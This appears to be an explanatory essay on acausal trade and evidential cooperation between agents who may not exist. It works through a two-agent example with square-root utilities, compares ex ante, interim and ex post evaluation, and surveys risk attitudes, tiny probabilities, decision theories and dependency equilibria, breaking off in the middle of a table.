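# When to compromise with agents who may not exist

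## The decision and the ideas it needs

An agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by spending some of its resources on another agent's goal, provided that the other agent does the same in return. Ordinary trade and political coalitions both rely on this, and they work partly because the parties can find each other, talk, and punish cheats. A small literature in decision theory and economics is about whether such exchanges can make sense when the parties can do none of these things. This is usually called *acausal trade*, which means mutual benefit between agents who cannot affect or contact each other but can reason about each other's choices. In the hardest cases, neither agent can confirm that the other exists.

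This literature often concerns agents who are very far away. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers civilisations in parts of a large universe that no signal can connect. Each has its own values and cares about what happens elsewhere. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL, means cooperating with distant, similar reasoners because one's own choice is evidence about theirs. A problem with the same structure can arise between just two people.

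### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are in separate places and have no contact. Each has one unit of resources and a cause to spend it on. Ana's utility is the square root of the resources that go to her cause in her own place, plus the square root of the resources that go to it in Ben's place. Ben's utility works the same way for his cause. Each could give a share x to the other's cause and keep 1 − x for their own. Ana does not know whether Ben exists. He is her *counterpart*, which means another agent with different goals, who may or may not exist, with whom she is considering a compromise.

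If Ana and Ben both exist and neither gives anything, each gets √1 = 1 from home and nothing from the other place. Suppose instead that each gives 0.36. Ana's own spending then brings her √0.64 = 0.8, a loss of 0.2, but Ben's gift brings her √0.36 = 0.6. She ends up with 1.4 instead of 1, and so does Ben.

The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. The first resources spent on a cause in a given place do the most good, and before the deal nobody in Ben's place spends anything on Ana's cause. If utility were proportional to resources, Ana would give up 0.36 to receive 0.36 and gain nothing.

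A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, compares utility with temperature in this respect. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call the second temperature twice the first. Once we fix the zero and the unit, we can work out the other utilities from the agent's choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a fair coin toss between a better one and a worse one, then the utility of that outcome is exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions has a utility function of this kind and ranks lotteries by *expected utility*, which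 is the sum of each possible result's utility times its probability.

The arbitrary scale will cause problems later. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by a hundred changes nothing about Ben, but anyone who maximises the plain sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities will then put nearly everything into Ben's cause. For the same reason, the fact that Ana and Ben each gain 0.4 shows only that they gain equally on the scales this example happens to use.

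Some vocabulary from bargaining theory lets us avoid the comparison. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. The outcome without a deal is not Pareto optimal, since both parties prefer 1.4 to 1. Strictly, neither is the exchange of 0.36, because an even split in both places gives each of them 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without a compromise, here 1 each for Ana and Ben when both exist.

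Pareto optimality alone is a weak recommendation. If both places devoted nine tenths of their resources to Ana's cause, she would get about 1.90 and Ben about 0.63. This split is Pareto optimal, since Ben could get more only if Ana got less, but Ben would do better by staying out.

The utilities in the example are also *additively separable*, which simplifies the analysis. An agent's total utility is the sum of what each agent contributes to it in its own place, so the value of Ben's gift to Ana does not depend on what Ana does at home. Treutlein relies on this assumption for many results and acknowledges that it excludes some preferences. For example, it does not fit someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere, or someone for whom a good has diminishing returns across the whole world rather than within each place.

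### When to judge a deal

So is the exchange of 0.36 good for Ana? It depends on when one asks. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared several concepts of efficiency that differ, among other things, in the stage at which one evaluates each person's welfare. Economists distinguish three such stages, which carry over to agents who may not exist:

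- *Ex ante*: before any agent knows anything, including whether it exists itself.
- *Interim*: when an agent knows that it exists and what it wants, but not whether its counterpart exists.
- *Ex post*: after all the facts are in.

Four things can happen to Ana's cause. The figures assume that anyone who exists keeps the deal.

| Who exists | Utility for Ana's cause without the deal | With the deal |
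|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.4 |
| Only Ana | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The ex post judgement uses only the row that came true. The interim judgement uses the first two rows, since Ana knows that she exists, and weights them by the probability p that Ben does. Her expected utility with the deal is 0.8 + 0.6p, which is more than the 1 she gets without it whenever p is above one third. The ex ante judgement uses all four rows. If Ana and Ben each exist independently with probability p, the expected utility for Ana's cause is p without the deal and 1.4p with it.

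Asking whether a compromise should aim at probabilistic or realised gains conflates two questions.

One of them is the distinction between judging a choice by what the agent knew when she made it (interim) and judging it by how things turned out (ex post). Let p be one half. Ana expects 1.1 from the deal, which is more than the 1 she gets without it, but if Ben turns out not to exist, she gets only 0.8 and her gift benefits nobody. Given what she knew, accepting the deal was still not a mistake, just as insuring a house is not a mistake if it never burns down. A rule that forbade Ana to risk any realised loss would forbid every gift, even if she were 99.9% sure that Ben exists, because any gift leaves her worse off in the row where she is alone. Such a rule is far too strict for someone who cannot find out which row she is in. The ex post standpoint starts to matter if she can find out before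 she has to make the gift.

The other, stranger question is whether to judge the deal ex ante or at the interim stage. If p is one quarter, the deal raises the expected utility for Ana's cause from 0.25 to 0.35 ex ante, but lowers it from 1 to 0.95 at the interim stage. Between the two stages, Ana learns nothing about Ben, only that she herself exists. This rules out the row in which only Ben exists, and the benefit in that row is what made the deal worthwhile.

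One might object that if Ana never exists, the 0.6 is nobody's utility, so its row should be dropped. The two standpoints would then agree again, because the ex ante figures would just be the interim ones multiplied by p. Whether to drop the row depends on what Ana wants. If she wants only her own comfort, the row should go, because nothing in a world without her can provide that. But Ben's gift can reduce hunger even if she never exists, so the row should stay if that is what she wants.

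The two standpoints can differ even when everyone involved exists. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows this with an ordinary sale. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each trader's two values are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Myerson calls a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20 "strong", since few prices suit them, and the others "weak". A mediator has to propose terms that give weak traders no reason to pose as strong ones. Under one plan, the expected gain is $0 for a strong trader and $33.33 for a weak one, which averages $16.67 for someone who does not yet know which they will be. Under another, the expected gains are $5 and $25, which average $15. Both traders should prefer the first plan before they learn their values, but a seller who already knows that he is strong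 prefers the second. Even the first plan is flawed ex post, because one time in twelve a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

Whether a plan is Pareto optimal also depends on the standpoint from which it is judged. Suppose that Ana and Ben both exist and can see the same coin toss, and that both places give nine tenths to Ana's cause on heads and nine tenths to Ben's on tails. Either result is Pareto optimal after the toss (ex post). But before the toss (ex ante), each party expects only about 1.26, and an even split regardless of the coin would give each of them 1.41. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains the difference through the weights that a plan implicitly puts on the parties. Ex post efficiency allows the weights to vary between states of the world (here three to one for Ana on heads and three to one for Ben on tails), while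 ex ante efficiency requires the same weights in every state.

The verdict can change as information arrives, so it matters when the parties commit. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how the timing of commitment interacts with private information. Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example of a rule that is efficient, given people's incentives, but that everyone subject to it may vote to reject. Ana and Ben are an extreme case, because committing ex ante would have meant committing before either of them existed.

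### How Ana chooses

The figures so far assume that Ben, if he exists, gives his share. Ana cannot make him do it, and he will never learn what she did. Whether her gift gets her anything depends on how she thinks one should choose.

*Causal decision theory* is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. Ana's gift does not cause Ben's, and giving leaves her 0.2 worse off whatever he does, so on this view she should keep her whole unit. If Ben reasons the same way, they both end up with 1.

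*Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should judge an act by what one would expect to be true given that one does it. If Ben exists and thinks much as Ana does, her giving is evidence that he gives too. Treutlein starts with the clearest case, two artificial agents with identical source code, where one agent's choice is strong evidence about the other's. Ana and Ben are presumably less alike, and the less alike they are, the weaker the evidence her choice provides about his.

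An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best before it saw its evidence, even if that evidence shows that the policy now loses more than it gains. Suppose p is again one quarter, and an updateless Ana treats her own existence as one more piece of evidence and cares about her cause in worlds without her. If she also assumes that Ben would follow the same policy, she gives the 0.36, although given what she now knows she expects to lose 0.05 by doing so. An evidential Ana who starts from what she now knows would refuse.

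### Where the question comes from

Bargaining theory, which goes back to John Nash's work around 1950, is about which of the many possible agreements the parties should settle on. In its basic form, the parties know who is taking part and can bind themselves to the result. In 1955 John Harsanyi published an aggregation theorem, which gives conditions under which a group's choices must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 1967 he introduced a general model of games whose players have different information. Treutlein adapts the 1967 model to distant civilisations that are unsure of each other's values and circumstances.

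The uncertainty about existence comes from the writing on acausal trade. Treutlein considers a series of posts that Stuart Armstrong published in 2017 the most important earlier work. Armstrong imagines a set of rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and wants to maximise its own utility uᵢ. It can act only inside its room, where it may sacrifice some of its own utility to raise that of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the other agents want. The example of Ana and Ben is the two-room case.

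Armstrong simplifies the problem to get answers. He assumes a finite number of rooms and takes each utility function, including its scale, as given. He counts a deal as fair when both sides gain the same amount on those scales. He also excludes *pre-existence deals*, which cover every agent who might have existed and which those who do exist honor. His agents therefore reason from the interim standpoint, and he warns that allowing such deals could change the subject radically. Without them, he finds a *double decrease*, in which a less probable counterpart both delivers less often and is offered less.

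### The decisions in order

Someone in Ana's position has to settle the following, and a "no" at either of the first two steps can end the matter.

1. Is a deal worth having at all, given how likely the counterpart is to exist, and how large a share should she offer?
2. Would the counterpart, if it exists, act on the deal?
3. Must she still pay once she learns that the counterpart does not exist, or that the deal now costs her more than it brings?
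4. Should all the parties maximise one weighted sum of their utilities, and can they do so if they disagree about the probabilities?
5. What should the weights be, when the scale of each utility function is arbitrary?
6. What would each party have got without a deal, and which possible agents count as parties in the first place?

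## What a deal is worth while the counterpart's existence is uncertain

At the interim stage, the exchange of 0.36 is good for Ana only if the probability that Ben exists is above one third. But 0.36 was an arbitrary amount, and Ana can offer less, so a deal with a less likely counterpart may still be worth making.

Let q be the probability that Ana assigns to Ben's existence, and suppose that Ben, if he exists, assigns the same probability to hers. (The letter p, which stood for this so far, has another meaning in some examples below.) Suppose also that Ben gives the same share x as she does. A chance that he exists but gives nothing would simply lower q. Ana's expected utility is then

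√(1 − x) + q√x.

Giving slightly more reduces her payoff at home by 1/(2√(1 − x)) per unit and adds an expected q/(2√x) per unit in return. She should raise x until the two are equal, at x = q²/(1 + q²). The deal is then worth √(1 + q²) to her, compared with 1 if she keeps everything.

| Probability q | Share each gives | Expected utility | Realised change if Ben exists | Realised change if he does not |
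|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | +0.414 | (cannot happen) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.118 | +0.342 | −0.106 |
| 0.25 | 0.059 | 1.031 | +0.213 | −0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 1.005 | +0.095 | −0.005 |

At q = 0.25, Ana would lose 0.05 from an exchange of 0.36 but gain 0.031 from an exchange of 0.059. With square-root returns, some deal is worth making at any q above zero, because the expected marginal return, q/(2√x), exceeds the marginal cost of giving when x is small enough.

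### The double decrease

The gains shrink quickly as the probability q falls. For small q, √(1 + q²) is close to 1 + q²/2, so halving q cuts the gain to about a quarter. Armstrong pointed out this double decrease. If Ana and Ben each think the other is unlikely to exist, they agree on a small exchange, and Ben's gift is worth only about q to Ana if it comes. It comes with probability q, so she expects about q² from it. She gives up about q²/2 to make her own gift, so her expected net gain is about q²/2.

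Other smooth trade-off curves give the same result. Suppose that raising the other party's utility by y lowers your own by y²/2. Each party then raises the other's utility by q, gives up q²/2 of its own, and receives q with probability q. The net expected gain is exactly q²/2.

It takes many possible counterparts to make up for this uncertainty. If there are n possible counterparts in the same position as Ben, each with probability q of existing, the best symmetric deal is worth √(1 + nq²). A hundred such counterparts at q = 0.1 are therefore worth as much to Ana as one who certainly exists, even though ten of the hundred exist on average.

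Compromise loses much less of its value when everyone agrees that one type of player is rare than when each type believes that most other players share its own values. A type here is a set of values and circumstances. In Treutlein's example of the first situation, there are two types, one three times as common as the other. Without a compromise, the common type expects a utility of 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. With one, they expect about 0.92 and 0.39, so the rare type's expected utility rises by more than half.

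### Square roots and logarithms

How much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein compares two cases in a world with so many players, each in its own universe, that nearly all of a player's utility comes from what the others do. Each player believes that any other player is of its own type with probability p and of the other type with probability 1 − p. So even without a compromise, it expects a fraction p of the others to work for its cause.

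The compromise in these examples is the *Nash bargaining solution*, the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The two types are symmetric here, so the solution treats them alike.

With square-root returns, this is Ana and Ben's problem again, with q replaced by the ratio (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.9, the ratio is one ninth and the gain is √(1 + 1/81) − 1, or about 0.6%. In the other case each player has r units of resources, and a cause that receives some of them gets a utility equal to the logarithm of the amount. The best deal then gives a fraction 1 − p of each player's resources to the other type's cause. Treutlein's formulas yield the following gains, as percentages of what each type expects without a deal:

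| Belief that another player is of the other type | Square root | Logarithm, r = 100 | Logarithm, r = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | no trade | 0.7% |

The percentages depend on where we set the zero of utility, which the logarithm puts at one unit of resources. We can avoid this dependence by comparing how fast the absolute gain falls. When the belief in the other type drops by a factor of five, from 0.5 to 0.1, the gain drops by a factor of 37 with square roots. With logarithms and r = 10⁹ it drops by a factor of 5.5, almost in proportion to the belief.

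A small share of a large amount is worth a lot under logarithmic utility. A hundredth of the resources gives a cause 10% of the utility of the whole under square-root utility, and 78% under logarithmic utility with r = 10⁹. As belief in the counterpart's existence falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best gift under square-root utility shrinks from half of the giver's resources to about 1.2%, and its utility to the recipient falls from 71% to 11% of that of the whole. Under logarithmic utility, the gift shrinks from half to a tenth, but its utility falls only from 97% to 89%. The counterpart is still less likely to deliver, but what it delivers is worth nearly as much as before.

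Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler (2018) asked in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considers how two actors with logarithmic utility and equal starting shares would divide such a windfall. If total resources grow by half, an actor who ends up with 90% of them gains more than twice as much utility as one who ends up with 50%. If resources grow a thousandfold, the actor with 90% gains only about 9% more, so getting a decent share matters much more than enlarging it.

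Those actors know that the other exists. Treutlein adds that the same diminishing returns also protect a deal when the actors are unsure of this. How far one can rely on this protection is an empirical question about the cause's returns. A cause with constant returns still gains nothing from an exchange. With logarithmic returns, unlike square-root returns, trade stops altogether once (1 − p)r falls to 1 or below, because the share on offer is then too small to benefit the other type. This is why the entry for r = 100 and a belief of 0.01 shows no gains.

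### Why accept a deal that may end in a loss?

In the earlier case with a single Ben and q = 0.5, Ana gives 0.2 and has an even chance of ending up with 0.894 instead of 1 without having helped anyone. Why should she agree to this?

The argument in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* for maximising expected utility is that a sensible rule should consider every possible outcome and weight each by its probability. Here the possible gain of 0.342 is as likely as the possible loss of 0.106 and more than three times as large.

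The more formal argument relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. They require that Ana can compare any two lotteries and that her rankings are transitive. If she ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two must be as good to her as the middle one (continuity). If she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion (independence). If her preferences satisfy these axioms and she has the utilities we gave her, she prefers the deal. To refuse it with those utilities, she has to reject one of the axioms, and the usual candidate is independence.

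The square root already includes Ana's dislike of gambling with resources. She would rather have half a unit for certain than an even chance of one unit or nothing. Marking the deal down a second time for being risky needs a separate justification.

If there are many possible counterparts, Ana may not have to choose between expected and realised gains. Suppose again that there are a hundred possible Bens at q = 0.1, and that each exists independently of the others. Ana gives away half of her unit in portions of 0.005. Her own spending brings her 0.707, and each Ben who exists adds 0.071. She ends up worse off than with no deal only if four or fewer of them exist, which has a probability of about 2.4%.

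This depends heavily on the independence. Suppose instead that a single fact, such as the size of the universe, settles the matter: with probability 0.1 the universe is large and all hundred exist, and otherwise Ana is alone. Her expected utility is still 1.414, but now nine times out of ten she ends up with 0.707. Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish between the two situations. An agent who minds risk should care a lot about the difference, and uncertainty about distant civilisations looks more like the second one. (Treutlein thinks that there probably is a large or infinite universe, in which case the odds are much better than one in ten.)

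### Finding out first

Suppose Ana and Ben can each check for free whether the other exists before giving anything. If both exist, they split evenly and get 1.414 each. If Ana is alone, she keeps everything and gets 1. At q = 0.5, she expects 1.207 before she checks, compared with 1.118 if she has to decide without checking. If she can check, she never ends up worse off than she would without a deal.

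"Wait for realised gains" is good advice here, even if finding out whether the counterpart exists takes a fair amount of resources. At q = 0.5, each could spend up to 14% of their resources on finding out and still do at least as well as with a blind exchange. The relative benefit is larger when the counterpart is unlikely to exist. At q = 0.1, finding out raises the expected gain about eightfold, from 0.005 to 0.041, because it lets Ana make a large gift in the rare case where the counterpart exists.

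I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one if the information is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls this conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions, one of which is that looking at the information doesn't change anything the decision's success depends on. If Ben would give only to someone who would have given without looking, Ana may lose his gift by looking. This problem is part of the question of whether a deal still binds once the facts are known.

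In the cases this literature covers, though, an agent usually can't check whether the other exists. The LessWrong entry *Acausal Trade* describes agents who may lack any direct evidence of each other's existence. Cosmology or biology might shift Ana's estimate of q, and she should wait for such results if they are coming soon and she would lose little by waiting. If no further evidence will ever arrive, waiting for it amounts to refusing the deal, and at q = 0.5 she loses 0.118 in expectation by refusing.

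### Returns that nobody observes

Ana will never see what Ben does for her cause. In the forum question *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, a sceptic raises a similar point about two agents so far apart that neither can verify that the other exists. The sceptic grants that the trade might make sense if they could deduce each other's existence without empirical evidence, but sees no reason for either to think the other is similar enough to cooperate with. The sceptic adds that if they could check compliance, calling the trade acausal would be misleading.

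The worry about similarity is about whether the counterpart would reciprocate, and we are assuming for now that it would. Ana needs only a probability that the counterpart exists, not proof, and the formula above works with any probability q.

A benefit can count for an agent even if she never observes it, because in decision theory the utility function applies to everything about the world that matters to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consequence, strictly speaking, has to describe the whole world in which the decision-maker finds herself. So if Ana cares about hunger itself, Ben's gift counts whether or not she hears about it, just as a bequest to charity counts for the person who leaves it. An unseen gift is worth nothing to her only if all she wants is the satisfaction of seeing results.

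A better version of the objection is that Ana gets no feedback, so a mistaken q stays mistaken, whereas an investor who overestimates her returns will eventually notice. At q = 0.5 each gives 0.2, and this exchange has a positive expected value as long as the probability supported by the evidence is above 0.236. The ratio is similar for other values of q, so Ana can overestimate the probability by about a factor of two without doing worse than she would by keeping everything. But estimates of whether some distant agent exists may well be off by more than that. If Ana uses q = 0.5 and the right probability is 0.1, giving 0.2 loses her 0.061 in expectation.

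### Buyers of insurance and other cautious agents

Some agents want a compromise as insurance against terrible outcomes. A counterpart who may not exist can't guarantee that protection, so these agents have reason to prefer counterparts who do exist, even if an unlikely one offers better terms on average.

Suppose that Ana regards any result below 0.95 as a disaster. She then rejects the gift of 0.2, because it leaves her with 0.894 half of the time. But she can give 0.0975 instead, which guarantees her 0.95. If Ben gives the same, her expected value is 1.106, which preserves nine tenths of the expected gain from the gift of 0.2. If she instead regards anything below 1.2 as a disaster, she prefers to give 0.2, because that gives her an even chance of avoiding disaster, while on her own she is certain to get only 1.

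An agent that wants insurance can still trade with uncertain counterparts in some cases. Its preference is consistent with expected utility theory, which allows a utility function with a sharp drop at some threshold. But the preference violates additive separability, because the value of Ben's gift now depends on how much Ana has at home. The agent may even benefit from trading with uncertain counterparts first to increase its expected holdings, then using the proceeds to buy firmer guarantees.

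A more radical proposal changes the rule for evaluating gambles. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends *risk-weighted expected utility*, which adds an attitude to risk to the usual utilities and probabilities. In her example, someone chooses between a stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1, with an 80% chance of adding 3, a 30% chance of adding a further 2 and a 1% chance of adding another 1. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results to the guaranteed 1 gives 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up. Buchak lets people replace each probability p with a weight r(p). A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which turns 80% into 64% and 30% into 9%. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, so this person clearly prefers the stable job.

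Ana's deal at q = 0.5 guarantees her 0.894 and has a 50% chance of adding 0.447. If she weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the 50% chance counts as 25%, so the deal is worth 1.006 and her gain shrinks from 0.118 to about 0.006.

However, the gift of 0.2 is too large for someone with this attitude. A cautious Ana should act like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who thinks that Ben exists with probability 0.25. If Ben is equally cautious, they exchange 0.059 and each values the deal at 1.031. They keep some of the gain, but it becomes negligible for unlikely counterparts because it now falls with the fourth power of q. At q = 0.1, it is about 0.00005.

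Having independent counterparts also reduces this effect. With r(p) = p², a gamble is worth the expected result of the worse of two independent tries. For the hundred independent Bens, this lowers Ana's gain from 0.414 to about 0.29, so the deal is still good. If the hundred exist only in a large universe, the same gifts are worth 0.778 to her, and she should refuse.

Whether it is rational to weigh risks this way is controversial. Buchak argues that such people consistently pursue what they value, and that her theory needs strictly weaker axioms than expected utility does. The main complaints listed in the encyclopedia are that people who reject independence may turn down free information and may make plans that they later want to abandon. The first problem does not arise in this example, since the cautious Ana values a free look at 1.104, more than the 1.031 she gets from a blind exchange.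 In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, so the apparent counterexamples give no reason to abandon it. If he is right, a cautious Ana still gives less, but she does so because her utilities differ from the ones we assumed.

### Very small probabilities

With a single counterpart, a tiny probability has little effect. If Ben's probability is one in a million, Ana's best gift is about a trillionth of her resources, and it hardly matters whether she makes it. A tiny probability becomes a problem when it comes with an enormous number of counterparts. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the universe contains 10¹⁴ agents in Ben's position, and that Ana is otherwise alone. By the formula √(1 + nq²), the deal is worth about 10, compared with 1 for keeping everything. But she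 has to give away 99% of her resources, and in all but one case in a million she ends up with a utility of 0.1.

Many people find this absurd. Monton (2019) argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this policy under the name "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to deal with a coin game that has an infinite expected payoff.

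It is hard to say which probabilities are small. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large N. The game is obviously worth playing, but each value of K is extremely unlikely, so someone who ignores every unlikely possibility has nothing left to evaluate. Similarly, Ben might exist with probability 0.5 while each fully detailed description of him, down to the number of hairs on his head, has a probability close to zero. If Ana applies the cutoff to these descriptions, she ignores Ben altogether.

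Pruss considers a more charitable reading, on which one discards unlikely possibilities only until their total probability reaches the cutoff. But the theory doesn't determine which ones to discard, and in his game the answer depends on whether one starts from the low payoffs or somewhere else. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise versions of the policy, including one that discards the extreme ends of a gamble, either lead to verdicts as fanatical as the ones they were meant to avoid or produce circular preferences. He also argues that letting the cutoff vary with context does not help.

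Giving up on discounting also has a drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas point out in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". They sort all decision theories into timid and reckless ones (see the *Paper summary*). A timid theory sometimes requires turning down a long shot however much there is to win, while a reckless one sometimes requires taking a gamble that will almost certainly end in disaster. Ana has to choose between them in the case of the 10¹⁴ agents. She can avoid the choice if the probability that she has any counterparts is something like 0.1 or 0.5, because no reasonable cutoff would exclude a probability that large.

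## Whether the others will act on the compromise

The figures for Ana's deals so far assume that Ben, if he exists, gives exactly when she does. Suppose she is less sure of him. Her gift costs her c in utility, and his gift brings her b. By evidential decision theory, she should give whenever

q · b · [P(Ben gives | Ana gives) − P(Ben gives | Ana does not give)] > c.

D is the difference between these two probabilities, both of which are conditional on Ben's existence. In an exchange of 0.2, Ana gives up 0.106, and she gains 0.447 if Ben reciprocates. At q = 0.5, D therefore has to exceed about 0.47 for Ana to gain in expectation.

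However generous Ben is, Ana should give only if doing so makes him sufficiently more likely to give. Suppose he gives with probability 0.95 if she gives and 0.55 if she doesn't. The difference, D, is only 0.4, and she should keep her resources, because she has a good chance of getting his gift anyway. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, D is 0.5 and she should give, even though Ben is much less likely to give whatever she does.

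The test does not depend on how likely Ben is to give in the first place, because the utilities are additively separable. *Appendix*, a companion note to a forum post on the prisoner's dilemma, shows what happens when they are not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a lone defector gets 4, the payoffs are additively separable, and a player should cooperate if the chance that the two decisions are linked is above one third. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is between one third and one half, depending on how likely the other player is to cooperate when the decisions are not linked.

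Ana and Ben can still make a deal when D is low, by exchanging less. The best exchange is the one we found earlier, with q replaced by qD. At q = 0.5 and D = 0.2, each should give about 0.01, for an expected gain of 0.005.

### What contact and prediction would change

If Ana follows causal decision theory, she gives nothing, however similar Ben is to her, because her gift has no effect on his. Causal decision theorists can still cooperate if they can bind themselves. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) recounts a scheme by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in which one player commits to cooperating if the other does, the other then commits to cooperating, and an external mechanism penalizes breaking a commitment. Computer programs can cooperate without such a penalty. *Program Equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge) describes an idea that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, in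 which each player submits a program whose behaviour can depend on the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is the same and defects if it isn't. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Ana can't use either method, because she has no way to send Ben a program and nobody would punish either of them for breaking a promise.

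Suppose Ben can predict Ana, and gives only if he predicts that she will. D is then close to 1, so an evidential Ana gives. A causal Ana refuses if Ben has already made his prediction, since she can no longer change it. If he will base it on a later version of her, she can cause a favourable prediction by committing herself first. But Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that such precommitment does not cover distant agents, because their similarity to her doesn't come from a future version of her.

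Evidential cooperation does not require anyone to predict a particular partner. In a list of answers to common objections, a comment on Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2024) notes that participants in classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other agent is cooperating, while participants in evidential cooperation don't. Information about the others can even remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a game played by post in which a postal worker reliably predicts that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect and tells you so before you send your answer. Your choice is then hardly any evidence about theirs, and the same would be true if he told you that all of them had cooperated.

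### Similar reasoners in a large universe

The game in that story comes from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, between giving every other participant $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. Someone who takes while the other 19 give gets $43. Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should give, because the reasoning that leads one of them to give will lead the others to give too. He called this *superrationality*. By the test above, a participant should give even without perfect similarity, as long as doing so raises the probability that each of the others gives by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

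A participant called Dennis might consider the rule "give, unless your name is Dennis". Oesterheld argues that Dennis would choose this rule because he wants to be the exception, and that a similar reasoner called Dana would make an exception for Dana. If Dennis takes the money for this reason, he should expect the others to take it for similar reasons.

A standard objection to reasoning from correlations imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Gum protects against the abscesses, but chewers get more of them because they tend to have the gene. Reasoning from correlations seems to recommend giving up gum to get evidence that you don't have the gene, which would be silly. Oesterheld answers that the gene causes both the habit and the disease, whereas similar reasoners are linked because they reason the same way. Some decision theories therefore recommend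 both chewing the gum and cooperating. An evidential decision theorist may chew it too, since someone who has read about the gene before deciding learns little from her decision about whether she has it.

On Earth, we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. Oesterheld's case for ECL is that we lack such evidence about distant civilisations, and that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who think about such problems as we do. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can raise her own utility by 1, or raise that of agents with other values by 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If their reasoning is similar enough, each should help the other's cause.

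Weak correlations may be enough if there are many of them. Suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but that our cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point. We should then expect ten million more of them to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld adds that many of the others will very likely cooperate as long as they mostly decide independently of one another, so this isn't like betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize. In Ana's case, n counterparts who each exist with probability q make the best deal worth √(1 + n(qD)²). If they all certainly exist, she needs ten thousand Bens with a D of 0.01 to do as well as with one who always matches her choice.

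Ana may also help one agent and be helped by another. Suppose she can help only Ben's cause, Ben can help only Cleo's, and Cleo can help only Ana's. Ben's choice does not affect Ana's payoff, but she should still help him if doing so makes it sufficiently more likely that Cleo will help her.

For the general case, Oesterheld assumes n agents with unrelated goals who all decide alike. Each can produce either a benefit u for itself or a benefit v for each of k randomly chosen members of the group. If all of them help others, each agent can expect a benefit of n · (k/n) · v = kv, so they should help whenever kv is greater than u. In this idealised situation, an agent gives its own goals no priority over the others'.

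### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually look for *Nash equilibria*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Spohn proposed *dependency equilibria* to show how cooperation in a single round can be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. Each action with positive probability must give the player at least as much expected utility, conditional on taking it, as any alternative. The probabilities represent the players' beliefs about each other, and the players don't have to randomize their actions.

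In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The following beliefs are a dependency equilibrium.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| First player defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

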